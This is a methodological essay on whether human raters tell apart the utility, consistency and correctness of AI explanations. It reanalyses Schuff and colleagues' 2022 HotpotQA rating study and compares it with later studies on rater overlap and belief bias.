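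Studies that use the terms "utility" and "usefulness" differ in what they call useful and for what purpose. The 2022 utility item is about checking an answer the system has already given. Joshi and colleagues (2023), whom Brassard and colleagues cite, use "utility" for how much an explanation helps a person answer the question. An explanation that states the answer could be excellent for that purpose but no help in checking whether the answer is right. The Hoffman scale has a statement about usefulness for the user's goals, whatever those are. Other questionnaires include items on whether the tool itself is useful, and a person could agree with those without having read any explanations.

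"Helpfulness" has the opposite problem. Schuff and colleagues used it in 2020 for nearly the same item that they later called "utility", so a reader comparing the two studies by their labels would think they measured different things. Labels are also inconsistent within the 2022 paper, where one ranking of systems has the heading "human usability ratings" but its caption calls the same column "human utility ratings". These are different ratings, one of the whole system and the other of each explanation.

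## What happened when all three were rated together?

Only the ratings can show whether people judged utility, consistency and correctness separately or gave the same judgement three times. For the 2022 study, Schuff and colleagues recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers needed an approval rate above 90% and the site's "Master" qualification, and the study included two attention checks. Each person rated one system's output for 25 questions, drawn from a pool of 100 and shown in random order. With five people for each of fifteen systems, the study collected 1,875 ratings per questionnaire item.

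Ten of the systems were real entries to the HotpotQA leaderboard. Nine of them ranked between 3rd and 65th in February 2023, and the tenth, DecompRC, had no rank because only its answer scores were reported. Schuff and colleagues made the other five, which were synthetic, by combining "gold" material (the human reference) with random material. They call the sentences in an explanation "facts".

- **Gold answers, gold facts:** the correct answers with the reference sentences.
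- **Gold answers, all facts:** the correct answers with every sentence of all ten paragraphs. These explanations averaged 41 sentences, compared with 2.4 in the reference.
- **Gold answers, random facts:** the correct answers with as many sentences as the reference has, but taken from other articles.
- **Random answers, gold facts:** the reference sentences with a random piece of text as the answer, containing as many words as the correct one.
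- **Random answers, random facts:** both parts random.

Three of the synthetic systems break the usual link between good answers and good explanations, so their ratings show how raters respond when only the answer is bad, only the explanation is bad, or both are.

### Agreement among raters

Schuff and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a 5 and a 6 on a seven-point scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.42 for correctness, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility, so people often disagreed even about whether an answer was right. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average, was 1.88 points for utility and 2.13 for consistency.

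Researchers who label data usually take such low agreement as a sign of poor labels. Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted people's subjective impressions, noise included, rather than one correct label for each explanation. That is a fair defence of using averages, because individual differences partly cancel out. But low agreement can also mean that raters understood an item differently. For example, the utility item is ambiguous, so raters could disagree about every explanation that exposes a mistake.

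The kappa figures are also based on limited overlap between raters. If each person's 25 questions were drawn independently at random from the 100, two people rating the same system would have had only about six questions in common.

### The factor analysis

Schuff and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether automatic scores could replace human ratings. Most correlations between the two were below 0.5 on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two scores order the same cases. To look for broader patterns, they ran a factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measures by a few underlying variables called factors. Spearman developed the method to look for a general ability behind people's scores on different mental tests, according to *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, a comparison of factor analysis software.

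The analysis works in five steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of measures. Schuff and colleagues had twenty measures, which make 190 pairs. Four were ratings (correctness, utility, consistency and usability), one was the time people took, and fifteen were automatic scores.
2. Choose the number of factors. Of fourteen methods for making this choice, four pointed to four factors. No other number had as much support, but the suggestions ranged from 1 to 19.
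3. Find the four factors that best account for the correlations.
4. Rotate the factors. Many sets of factors fit the data equally well, and rotation picks one that is easy to interpret, ideally with each measure tied closely to a single factor. Schuff and colleagues used a common method called varimax.
5. Read off the loadings. A loading is the correlation between a measure and a factor.

The table places each measure under the factor on which it had its largest loading.

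| Factor | Ratings and time | Automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correctness (0.80) | Four scores for the answer (0.97 to 0.98) |
| 2 | None | Four scores for the explanation's sentences (0.82 to 0.97), joint exact match (0.58), joint-F1 (0.55) |
| 3 | Consistency (0.79), usability (0.74), utility (0.63), completion time (0.24) | Joint recall (0.64), LocA (0.56), joint precision (0.53) |
| 4 | None | Number of words (0.95), number of sentences (0.95) |

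Raters appeared to distinguish the answer from the explanation, but not utility from consistency. Schuff and colleagues describe the third factor as diffuse and hard to interpret because it mixes several kinds of rating. They conclude that the answer scores reflect perceived correctness and that no automatic score for explanations corresponds to any single rating.

The loadings leave more room for a difference between utility and consistency than the shared factor suggests. Squaring a loading gives the share of a measure's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 62% for consistency but only 40% for utility. If the third factor were all that connected the two ratings, their correlation would be the product of their loadings:

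0.79 × 0.63 ≈ 0.50

The true figure could be higher or lower, since Schuff and colleagues list only each measure's largest loading. The other 60% of the variation in utility might reflect a separate judgement, other factors or error. One utility item isn't enough to distinguish between these.

Utility and consistency were also unlikely to form separate factors because each construct had only one item. A factor represents what several measures have in common, and *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (2025) calls for at least three items per dimension. Correctness also had only one item, but it could share a factor with the four answer scores. Utility and consistency each had no similar group of scores to join, so they could easily have ended up on the same factor even if every rater had judged them separately.

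The answer scores would have formed a factor without any human ratings, because they are near-duplicates. All four compare the same answer with the same reference, so they all give 1 to a perfect match and 0 to an answer that shares no words with the reference. The fourth factor is also unsurprising, since explanations with more sentences have more words. But the correctness rating's loading of 0.80 shows that raters' judgements followed actual correctness fairly well.

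The small sample is another weakness. Each person gave one usability rating, so that measure has at most 75 separate values. Overall, there are fewer than four people per measure. The 2025 guidelines cite a common minimum of five to ten people per item and a scale that grades a sample of 50 as "very poor" and one of 100 as "poor". They add that researchers can defend a sample below 150 if the loadings are strong. Many loadings here are strong, but the strongest belong to the near-duplicates.

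Varimax also forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so the lack of correlation between the first and third factors is an assumption of the method rather than a finding. This assumption is doubtful because systems that answer well tend to explain well. According to the guidelines, varimax also makes it harder to detect a general factor behind all the measures. A rater's overall impression of a system would be such a factor. Other rotations, such as promax and oblimin, allow factors to correlate.

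One result suggests that the grouping is fragile. The formula for joint-F1 uses only joint precision and joint recall, but those two are on the third factor and joint-F1 is on the second. Joint-F1 probably has sizeable loadings on both factors, so a small difference decided where it went. Schuff and colleagues emphasize that joint-F1 shares no factor with a human rating, but they also report a moderate correlation between joint-F1 and consistency.

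### Good explanations with random answers

The average ratings of each system are easier to interpret than the factors. Utility and consistency run from 1 to 7 and usability from 0 to 100. The correctness figures appear as Schuff and colleagues printed them, but the scale is unclear.

| System | Utility | Consistency | Correctness | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers, gold facts | 6.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 83.3 |
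| Gold answers, all facts | 5.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 85.8 |
| Gold answers, random facts | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 15.8 |
| Random answers, gold facts | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| Random answers, random facts | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 23.3 |
| AMGN | 5.6 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 86.7 |
| DecompRC | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 78.3 |
| FE2H on ALBERT | 6.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 97.5 |
| GRN | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 68.3 |
| HGN | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 90.0 |
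| IRC | 6.3 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 83.3 |
| Longformer | 6.3 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 86.7 |
| S2G-large | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| SAE | 6.3 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 86.7 |
| Text-CAN | 6.3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 86.7 |

For fourteen of the fifteen systems, average utility and consistency differed by at most 0.6 points. The exception was the system with random answers and gold facts, which scored 5.4 for utility and 2.1 for consistency.

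This gap makes sense if raters read the items as intended. The explanation lets a reader reject the answer without showing where the answer came from, as with the imagined Ghanzi output that showed the right sentences but gave the wrong area.

Four of the systems combined gold or random answers with gold or random facts. When the answers were correct, replacing random facts with gold ones raised the utility and consistency ratings by 3.8 points each. When the answers were random, the same change raised utility by 2.5 points but slightly lowered consistency. Raters thus found relevant facts useful with either kind of answer, but they felt they understood the system only when the facts fitted the answer.

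The utility score of 5.4 also suggests that most raters did not misread "decide if the answer is correct" as "see that the answer is correct", since that misreading would have led them to score these explanations low. The same sentences still scored 0.8 points higher when the answers were correct. A minority of raters may have misread the item, or a wrong answer may have lowered their opinion of everything presented with it.

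Smaller differences between systems are less trustworthy because each system had its own five raters. If one of the five gives ratings two points lower than everyone else, the system's average falls by 0.4. The gap between 5.4 and 2.1 doesn't have this problem because the same five people gave both ratings to the same outputs, so a generally strict rater would have lowered both. In simulations by Schuff and colleagues, their correlations stabilized with as few as 20 questions, but that result concerns the number of questions, not the number of raters.

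The system that showed all the facts had a smaller gap in the same direction, with 5.6 for utility and 5.0 for consistency. Readers may have been able to find the evidence somewhere in the 41 sentences but not to tell which of them the system had used. With five raters, the gap could also be due to chance.

Despite its random answers, the system with gold facts shared the top tier of Schuff and colleagues' ranking with FE2H on ALBERT, because no other system matched or beat it on all six human measures. S2G-large beat it on five, but people took slightly longer per question with S2G-large. Longformer also beat it on five, but required slightly more mental effort.

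### The correctness column

According to the caption, the correctness averages are on a scale from 0 to 2. If so, raters accepted half of the random answers, which averaged 1.0, and slightly less than half of the answers from AMGN and DecompRC, which averaged 0.9. That is hard to believe, because FE2H on ALBERT averaged 1.9 and AMGN's answers matched the reference almost as well (an F1 of 0.83 against 0.84).

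The averages can also be read another way, because the rating screen numbered "incorrect" as 1 and "correct" as 2. On that scale, 1.0 means that raters rejected practically all the random answers, and 2.0 means that they accepted practically all the gold ones. But no system could then average 0.9. Perhaps the figures for AMGN and DecompRC use 0 for "incorrect" and 1 for "correct", so 0.9 would mean that raters accepted about 90% of their answers. This would fit the other results, but only the original data could confirm it. If the factor analysis used the same mixture of scales, that would also have distorted the loading for correctness.

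On the more plausible reading, the ratings for the system that paired gold answers with random facts are good evidence that raters judge correctness separately from utility and consistency. Its average correctness rating of 1.7 means raters accepted about 70% of its answers, although they rated its explanations only 2.4 for utility and 2.3 for consistency. Since the explanations contained nothing relevant, raters must have relied on what they already knew, on how plausible the answer sounded, or on a general willingness to believe the system, despite being told to use only the explanation.

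The explanation still made some difference. With the reference sentences, raters accepted practically all of the same kind of answers.

### How the choice of systems changes the correlation

The averages also make it possible to calculate how closely utility and consistency go together across systems. The correlations below are a new calculation from the rounded averages in the table, not figures from the paper. Each system's deviation is its average rating minus the mean for all the systems in the calculation:

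correlation = sum of (utility deviation × consistency deviation) / √(sum of squared utility deviations × sum of squared consistency deviations)

For the ten real systems, mean utility is 6.00 and mean consistency is 5.87, which gives:

1.50 / √(2.14 × 1.44) ≈ 0.85

The result changes with the systems included.

| Systems included | Correlation between utility and consistency |
|---|---|
| Ten real systems | 0.85 |
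| Nine real systems, without DecompRC | 0.60 |
| All fifteen systems | 0.83 |
| Fourteen systems, without random answers and gold facts | 0.98 |

Utility and consistency had a correlation of 0.98 across the fourteen systems, so a researcher who had tested only those systems could have concluded that the two items measure the same thing. But the correlation comes largely from the two systems with random facts, which scored below 3 on both items while the others scored about 5 or 6. A few points so far from the rest can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. Adding one system whose explanations were useful for judging its answers, but showed nothing about where the answers came from, lowers the correlation to 0.83.

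Even the figure for the real systems depends heavily on DecompRC, which had the lowest ratings of the ten on both items. Its explanations averaged 1.4 sentences, often too few for questions that need information from two articles. The other nine systems are so similar that chance differences between small groups of raters could explain much of the remaining variation.

How separable two ratings appear therefore depends on which answers and explanations people see. If every explanation is either good in both respects or bad in both, raters have no chance to show that they can tell the two qualities apart. A high correlation in such a study reflects the systems as much as the raters. Real systems are still the right sample for measuring how often the two qualities diverge in use, and the averages here suggest that they seldom diverged by much in question-answering systems of that period.

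System averages can also hide such differences, because explanations that are useful but leave the reasoning unclear can cancel out others that make the reasoning clear but aren't useful. Averages tend to correlate more strongly than individual ratings, which contain more random error.

Across all fifteen systems, consistency correlates more closely with usability (0.97, by the same calculation) than with utility (0.83). Again, the main reason is the system with random answers and gold facts. People found it useful for checking answers but unpleasant or frustrating to use, and its usability score was only 20.8 out of 100. The consistency item may have partly measured general satisfaction with a system, although people could also dislike systems whose answers don't follow from their explanations.

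The choice of systems may also explain why Schuff and colleagues found that joint-F1 became less correlated with most of the ratings over time. They calculated the correlation between joint-F1 and each rating among systems submitted within the same twelve months, then moved this window through three years of submissions. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak or negative for every rating except usability. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim for it. But the ten real systems were spread over three years, so each window contained only a few, and the fall could have come from which systems happened to be in each window.

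### What raters wrote

Participants could leave comments at the end, and three that Schuff and colleagues published help to explain the numbers. One rater complained that a question asked about two players but the system gave a correct answer, with an explanation, for only one. Careful people could disagree about how to rate such an answer when they had only two options, which may be one reason kappa for correctness was only 0.42.

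Another rater, the one who treated every answer as incorrect until the system proved it true, wrote that the system had not shown how it reached its answer because "it only told about other fights". This rater counted an answer as wrong if the explanation did not lead to it, so a low consistency rating would come with a low correctness rating. Most people who saw correct answers with random facts can't have followed the same rule, or they would have rejected nearly all of those answers.

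One rater could "see why the model thought it" but found no useful information in the explanation, the opposite of what happened with random answers and gold facts. Schuff and colleagues take the comment as a sign that people attribute thinking to the system, and they suggest measuring this in future studies. None of the fifteen systems had an average consistency rating more than 0.2 points above its average utility rating, so none clearly combined high consistency with low utility.

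## Do raters separate the dimensions in other studies?

The 2022 study had only one item per construct, so its factor analysis was unlikely to separate utility from consistency. Other researchers have asked several questions about each quality or collected many more ratings. None used exactly the same three items, and some had people rate chatbots or quiz questions instead of explanations, but their results still help show how well people keep related judgements apart.

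### Tests of separation

Evidence that two measures capture different things is called discriminant validity. One common test is the Fornell-Larcker criterion, which starts from each item's loading on the construct it is meant to measure. The average of the squared loadings is the average variance extracted (AVE), the share of the items' variation that the construct accounts for. If two items have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the AVE is (0.81 + 0.64) / 2, or about 0.73, and its square root is 0.85. A construct passes if this square root is higher than its correlation with every other construct, which means it has more in common with its own items than with any other construct.

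The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) makes a similar comparison directly from the correlations between items:

HTMT = average correlation between items of different constructs / √(average correlation among items of construct A × average correlation among items of construct B)

Suppose a questionnaire has two utility items that correlate at 0.70 and two consistency items that correlate at 0.60. The four correlations between a utility item and a consistency item are 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.50, which average 0.45. HTMT is then 0.45 / √(0.70 × 0.60), or about 0.69. If the four correlations averaged 0.62, HTMT would be 0.96, and the utility items would be almost as closely related to the consistency items as to each other. Researchers usually take values above 0.85 or 0.90 as a sign that two constructs are not distinct.

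Principal component analysis doesn't require the researcher to assign items to constructs. It replaces the items with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component is the one that accounts for the most variation. With five items, it accounts for 20% of the variation if the items are unrelated and 100% if they are perfectly correlated. But if every pair of items has a correlation of only 0.5, it accounts for 60%. A large first component therefore shows that the items have a lot in common, but they may still measure different things.

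Low correlations can mislead too, because of attenuation, the weakening of correlations by random error. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for it. The same observed correlation of 0.40 can then mean very different things:

| Reliability of each item | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
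| 0.4 | 1.00 |

HTMT largely avoids this problem because error weakens the correlations in both its numerator and its denominator. But it requires at least two items per construct, which rules it out for the 2022 ratings.

### Overlap in ratings of explanations

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 online shoppers to compare two kinds of explanation for why an AI had classified a product review as genuine or fake. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a list of reasons written by ChatGPT. Each person compared them for six reviews, which gave 996 sets of ratings. The questionnaire had thirteen statements covering six constructs.

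Three of the statements resemble the 2022 items. "The explanation helped me make a better decision" is close to perceived utility, and a statement about making the AI's decision process more transparent is close to perceived consistency. Perceived correctness has a rough counterpart in a statement that the explanation made the rater believe the AI had decided correctly. Naveed and colleagues assigned these statements to decision support, understandability and trust respectively. The HTMT values for all six constructs were:

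| | Cognitive load | Satisfaction | Decision support | Trust | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | .36 | | | | |
| Decision support | .33 | .92 | | | |
| Trust | .34 | .95 | .96 | | |
| Understandability | .34 | .99 | .95 | .97 | |
| Persuasiveness | .21 | .89 | .96 | .89 | .88 |

Outside the cognitive load column, all ten values are above 0.85, and seven are above 0.90. The Fornell-Larcker criterion gives the same result. Satisfaction has an AVE of 0.75, and the square root of that, 0.87, is below its correlation of 0.99 with understandability.

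Naveed and colleagues kept the six constructs anyway, because the items within each construct agreed well with one another and because earlier research treats the constructs as different in meaning and useful for designing explanations. But the agreement doesn't show that raters separated the constructs, since items within each construct would also agree if all the items measured a single overall impression. The earlier research is a good reason to ask about each construct, but not to report them as separate results, because raters can give similar ratings to different concepts.

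The researchers warn that the overlap makes any ranking of the constructs provisional. The overlap doesn't undermine their main finding, that people clearly preferred the written reasons. But their claim that each dimension "independently favored" the written reasons overstates the evidence, because five of the six results are largely the same preference measured five times.

The study's design probably increased the overlap. Raters said which of the two kinds of explanation was better, on a scale from −2 to +2, instead of scoring each explanation separately. Someone who strongly preferred written reasons could give nearly the same answer to every statement about every review. They might have separated the qualities better if they had judged one explanation at a time. The AI also classified all six reviews correctly, so raters never saw a good explanation of a wrong answer.

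Even the separation of cognitive load is doubtful. Its two statements, such as "It was more mentally demanding to understand the explanation," were the only ones where agreeing counted against an explanation, but the answer options still ran from "Much better Language-based" to "Much better Word-highlighting". A rater who found the highlighted words more demanding could reasonably have chosen either end. Such confusion would weaken the correlation with the other constructs even if raters did not distinguish between them. Cognitive load also had the most widely spread ratings of the six, with a standard deviation of 1.25 against 1.01 to 1.06 for the others, as one would expect if some raters read the scale backwards.

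### When perceived accuracy is one of the items

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate counterfactual explanations one at a time. Such an explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, such as a different smell that would have led it to classify a mushroom as poisonous instead of edible. The study used 85 explanations, for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease.

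For each explanation, participants answered five questions on a four-point scale with an "I don't know" option. The question on perceived accuracy asked whether the model's predicted class was accurate, which is nearly the same as perceived correctness. The others asked whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Cronbach's alpha for the five items was 0.88, and the first principal component accounted for 74.1% of the variation. Liedeker and colleagues concluded that the items measured one underlying quality and averaged them into a single score.

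That conclusion goes further than the two figures justify. If the four questions about the explanation correlated at 0.75 with each other, but perceived accuracy correlated at only 0.45 with each of them, alpha would be 0.89 and the first component would account for 71% of the variation. Both values are close to the reported ones, even though raters in this example would have noticeably distinguished the model's accuracy from the quality of its explanation. The individual correlations would show whether the actual raters did so, but the paper reports only the summary figures.

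If accuracy is a distinct dimension, averaging it with the others would also lower the score of an excellent explanation that convinced everyone the model was wrong. This is a milder version of the problem with joint-F1, which gives no credit for an explanation that reveals a wrong answer.

Some of the overlap may come from the raters rather than the explanations. Agreement between individual raters was low. If some raters are generous on every item and others are harsh on every item, all five items will correlate across the pooled ratings, even if no explanation is consistently better than another. Averaging the roughly 24 ratings each explanation received would remove much of this effect. The correlations between those averages would show whether the explanations that raters found understandable were also the ones they found convincing about the answer.

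### A correlation above 1

People also merge qualities when they rate whole chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that ranks language models by the preferences of a broad sample of the public. In a pilot study, 514 people each used six models for everyday tasks, such as planning meals or a trip, and rated them on 30 qualities. The researchers expected five factors: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness, and trust and safety.

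Some of the estimated correlations between factors in this model were above 1. The correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't be higher than 1, but this figure is an estimate of what the correlation would be without measurement error. The correction for attenuation can also give a figure above 1. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.84 and their observed correlation is 0.85, the corrected correlation is 0.85 / 0.84, or about 1.01. When the true correlation is close to 1, chance error can push the estimate slightly above 1. An estimate above 1 can also mean that the statistical model is wrong, for example because it splits one factor in two.

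Petrova and colleagues concluded that people don't make such fine distinctions and reduced the five factors to four. Trust and safety remained relatively distinct. The pilot suggests that raters may also fail to separate utility from consistency, since a chatbot's effectiveness and its reasoning differ in meaning at least as much. However, people in the pilot rated whole conversations, where they could seldom see good reasoning lead to a bad result.

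### The XEQ scale

*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* can be mistaken for evidence that raters separate the dimensions. The scale's 18 statements cover learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. In a pilot study, 238 people used it to rate a course adviser or a welfare application system, and each statement's loading on its assigned dimension was above the required 0.5.

This test would probably have succeeded even with a single underlying factor, because statements that all reflect one general impression will load highly on any factor the researchers assign them to. In fact, a scree plot, which shows how much variation each component accounts for, dropped sharply after the first component. Every statement also loaded above 0.5 in a one-factor model, and alpha for the whole scale was 0.956. The developers accept that there is one overarching factor but say that the four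 dimensions underpin it. To support this, they would need to show that the four-factor model fits better than the one-factor model or that the four factors do not correlate too closely, but the paper reports neither.

Eight of the 18 loadings in the four-factor model are above 1, with the highest at 1.16. In a model where each statement belongs to only one factor, a standardised loading is a correlation and can't exceed 1. So either the loadings are unstandardised, in which case 0.5 is not a meaningful threshold, or the model's estimates are invalid.

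The paper claims discriminant validity, but it uses the term to mean that the scale distinguishes good experiences from bad ones. People gave the good versions an average of 71 points out of 90 and the bad versions 58. This difference doesn't show whether learning is distinct from utility. The bad versions combined less variety, explanations that missed the user's purpose or level of knowledge, and little encouragement to interact, so raters had almost no chance to find an experience good in one respect and bad in another.

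### Evidence that raters can separate qualities

The clearest separation comes from *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer-generated quiz questions. Three postgraduate students rated 3,000 questions about short passages for seven qualities, including fluency, clarity, and whether the passage contained an answer. Correlations between the qualities ranged from 0.04 to 0.67.

Attenuation doesn't explain the lowest of these correlations, 0.04. Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of reliability, and the formula for alpha also gives the reliability of an average of several raters if raters are treated as items. After the students had reviewed their scores, the lowest agreement for any quality was 0.43, which gives the average of three raters a reliability of about 0.69. Correcting for this raises the correlation to no more than 0.06. Even with the lowest agreement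 from before the review, 0.18, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.10.

Another problem is that most questions received the top score. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average was 2.99 for relevance and 2.97 for fluency. A low correlation may therefore only reflect how few questions were irrelevant or badly written. Fu and colleagues also tested whether the scores for the seven qualities differed significantly, and most did. But this is weak evidence that the qualities are separate constructs, since one can get higher scores than another because its scale is more lenient.

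The students had advantages over typical crowdworkers. They specialised in the subject, had detailed guidelines, practised on 100 questions and discussed some disagreements. They could also check most of the qualities against the text. For example, a trained reader can show that a grammatical question has no answer in the passage. Utility and consistency are harder to check.

Ordinary crowdworkers can separate some qualities too. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 420 workers compared pairs of answers to search queries. People wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the others using retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The workers chose the better answer on seven dimensions, such as broad coverage, ease of following, and overall quality. Kendall's tau between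 the dimensions ranged from 0.18 to 0.57 and averaged 0.37. It was highest between broad and deep coverage and lowest between broad coverage and ease of following, which makes sense because a longer answer can cover more and be harder to follow.

Gienapp and colleagues interpret these low correlations as a sign that workers told the dimensions apart, but attenuation matters more here. Agreement between workers averaged only 0.19, or 0.41 after the researchers removed the least reliable workers. By the same formula as before, a combined judgement from five workers would have a reliability between about 0.54 and 0.78. The average correlation of 0.37 could then reflect a true correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate is rough because the correction was not designed for Kendall's tau. Even so, it is well below the values of 0.95 and above in the fake-review study, so these workers could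 have judged the dimensions much more separately.

The choice of texts is a likely reason one study found so much more overlap than the other. Comparison alone can't explain the difference, because both studies asked people to compare two texts. The shoppers always compared the same two kinds of explanation, and most of them strongly preferred one kind. The search workers compared bulleted lists, essays and news-style answers by different writers, and the strengths of these texts varied from pair to pair.

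Petrova and colleagues also found signs of separation in their main study, where over 23,000 people compared chatbots and could declare a tie. Overall, 10% of comparisons ended in a tie, but 65% did for trust, ethics and safety. If people had simply copied their overall preference to every question, the two rates would have been the same. Many evidently saw no reason in their conversation to trust one model more than the other.

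### Language models as raters

A language model might separate the dimensions better than people do because it doesn't get tired or bored partway through a questionnaire. Gienapp and colleagues tested this by giving the same comparisons to GPT-4o. The table shows each dimension's average correlation with the other six.

| Rater | Average correlation with other dimensions | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
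| Crowdworkers | 0.28 to 0.43 | Kendall's tau |
| GPT-4o, all dimensions in one request | 0.64 to 0.81 | Spearman's rho |
| GPT-4o, one dimension per request | 0.74 to 0.86 | Spearman's rho |

Tau is usually lower than rho for the same data, but this explains only part of the gap. A standard conversion for bell-shaped data turns the crowdworkers' tau values into rho values of about 0.41 to 0.61, and the two statistics should differ less when there are only three possible answers. Random error explains another part, since the crowdworkers' disagreements weakened their correlations more than the model's smaller inconsistencies did. After correcting for both, the difference between people and the model might be modest.

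GPT-4o was no better than people at separating the dimensions. Its agreement with human judgements was also low, between 0.00 and 0.16. Gienapp and colleagues suggest that the model formed a general preference in each comparison instead of judging each dimension individually.

Asking the model about one dimension at a time made the overlap worse, which is surprising because separate requests would be expected to prevent an answer about coverage from influencing the next answer about style. Gienapp and colleagues think the full list of dimensions may have helped the model to tell them apart. The same might be true of human raters, since a person who knows that a question about style is coming has less reason to count style under coverage.

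These results come from one older model, and today's models may do better. However, the much newer GPT-5.4 also gave overlapping ratings of similar qualities in *XAI-Arena*.

### Why ratings overlap

Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap they found to the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. A rater who likes an explanation may call it clear, trustworthy and useful without considering each quality separately. This probably accounts for some of the overlap, but the correlations alone can't show how much. The many ties for trust suggest that the effect is not complete, at least when people can say they see no difference.

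Another possibility is that the qualities really do occur together. A list of clear reasons may be both easier to understand than scattered highlighted words and more helpful for making a decision, in which case even perfect raters would rate it highly on both.

Scores on different dimensions can be strongly correlated even when no human assigns them. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) used computer programs to score six aspects of seven language models' reasoning on four sets of problems. Nine of the fifteen pairs of scores had correlations of 0.50 or higher, though no rater's overall impression could have influenced them. Some of the overlap was built in, because the robustness score counts only problems that the model first answered correctly. But the score for whether consecutive steps contradict each other had no significant correlation with any of the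 others, so models that gave more correct answers were not noticeably better at avoiding contradictions.

Similar wording adds to the overlap. In the fake-review study, one trust item was about believing that the AI had made the right decision, and one persuasiveness item was about being convinced that the review was, or was not, fake. When the AI has called a review fake, these mean the same thing. Decision support included feeling more confident about classifying the review, which is also hard to distinguish from being convinced. Raters who understood these questions would answer them similarly, so a high correlation between the items doesn't show that raters failed to separate two qualities.

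The written comments in the same study suggest a further reason, which Naveed and colleagues call "explanatory anchors". Participants treated an explanation as being about both the AI's reasoning and the review itself, often in the same sentence. One described it as showing "whether the review is good", while another wanted notes on why the highlighted words were relevant. Suppose the explanation is that the reviewer bought the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. This is both evidence that the review is fake and the AI's account of what it noticed.

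Perceived utility is about the case and perceived consistency is about the model, but an explanation that gives a good reason for the answer will seem to serve both purposes. A careful rater will therefore score both items highly without any halo effect. The two scores should differ when the evidence is good but the answer doesn't follow from it, as they did in the 2022 study when raters saw the right sentences with random answers.

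## Does the answer's correctness colour ratings of the explanation?

Ratings may overlap partly because a rater who believes an answer may think better of whatever explanation comes with it. A convincing explanation can also persuade a rater that a wrong answer is right.

Neither effect is necessarily a fault. Wrong answers often come from bad reasoning, so their explanations may really be worse, and a good explanation ought to affect what people believe. A rater's opinion of the answer contaminates the explanation's score only when it changes that score for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

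### Belief bias

Research on logical reasoning has found a similar problem called belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives two example arguments of the same form. The first argues that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The second swaps cigarettes and addictive things, and so concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive. Neither is valid. In the first, for example, both premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, which would make the conclusion false. But people often accept the first argument and usually reject the second.

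In the classic experiments, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people to judge arguments that varied in both validity and believability. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives these acceptance rates:

| Conclusion | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

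People accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when they didn't believe the conclusion, but validity made no difference to acceptance when they did. One explanation is selective scrutiny, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes as accepting believable conclusions uncritically and reasoning more thoroughly about unbelievable ones. If raters treat AI explanations this way, they will check them properly only when they doubt the answer.

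Reading order may matter too. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that when Evans and colleagues had participants think aloud, belief had more influence on those who looked at the conclusion first. Raters in the 2022 study saw the answer above the explanation and judged the answer's correctness first, which could have encouraged the same habit.

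Rating an explanation differs from judging an argument's validity, though, because a wrong answer can be a good reason to suspect the explanation that led to it. The truth of a conclusion is irrelevant to whether an argument is valid, so any influence of belief on that judgement is an error.

### Predicting a model's answers

Prior beliefs can also make people seem to understand a model when they are only answering the question themselves. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested this by asking 123 crowdworkers to predict a model's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. One model was fairly accurate, while the researchers had trained the other to find the last word of the question in the passage and give that word as its answer.

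Some participants saw the ten words that most affected the model's answer, according to one of two methods. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to each word. Integrated gradients adds up this sensitivity along a path from an empty input to the real one. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer.

| Model | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
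|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Last-word model | 16% | 69% | 58% |

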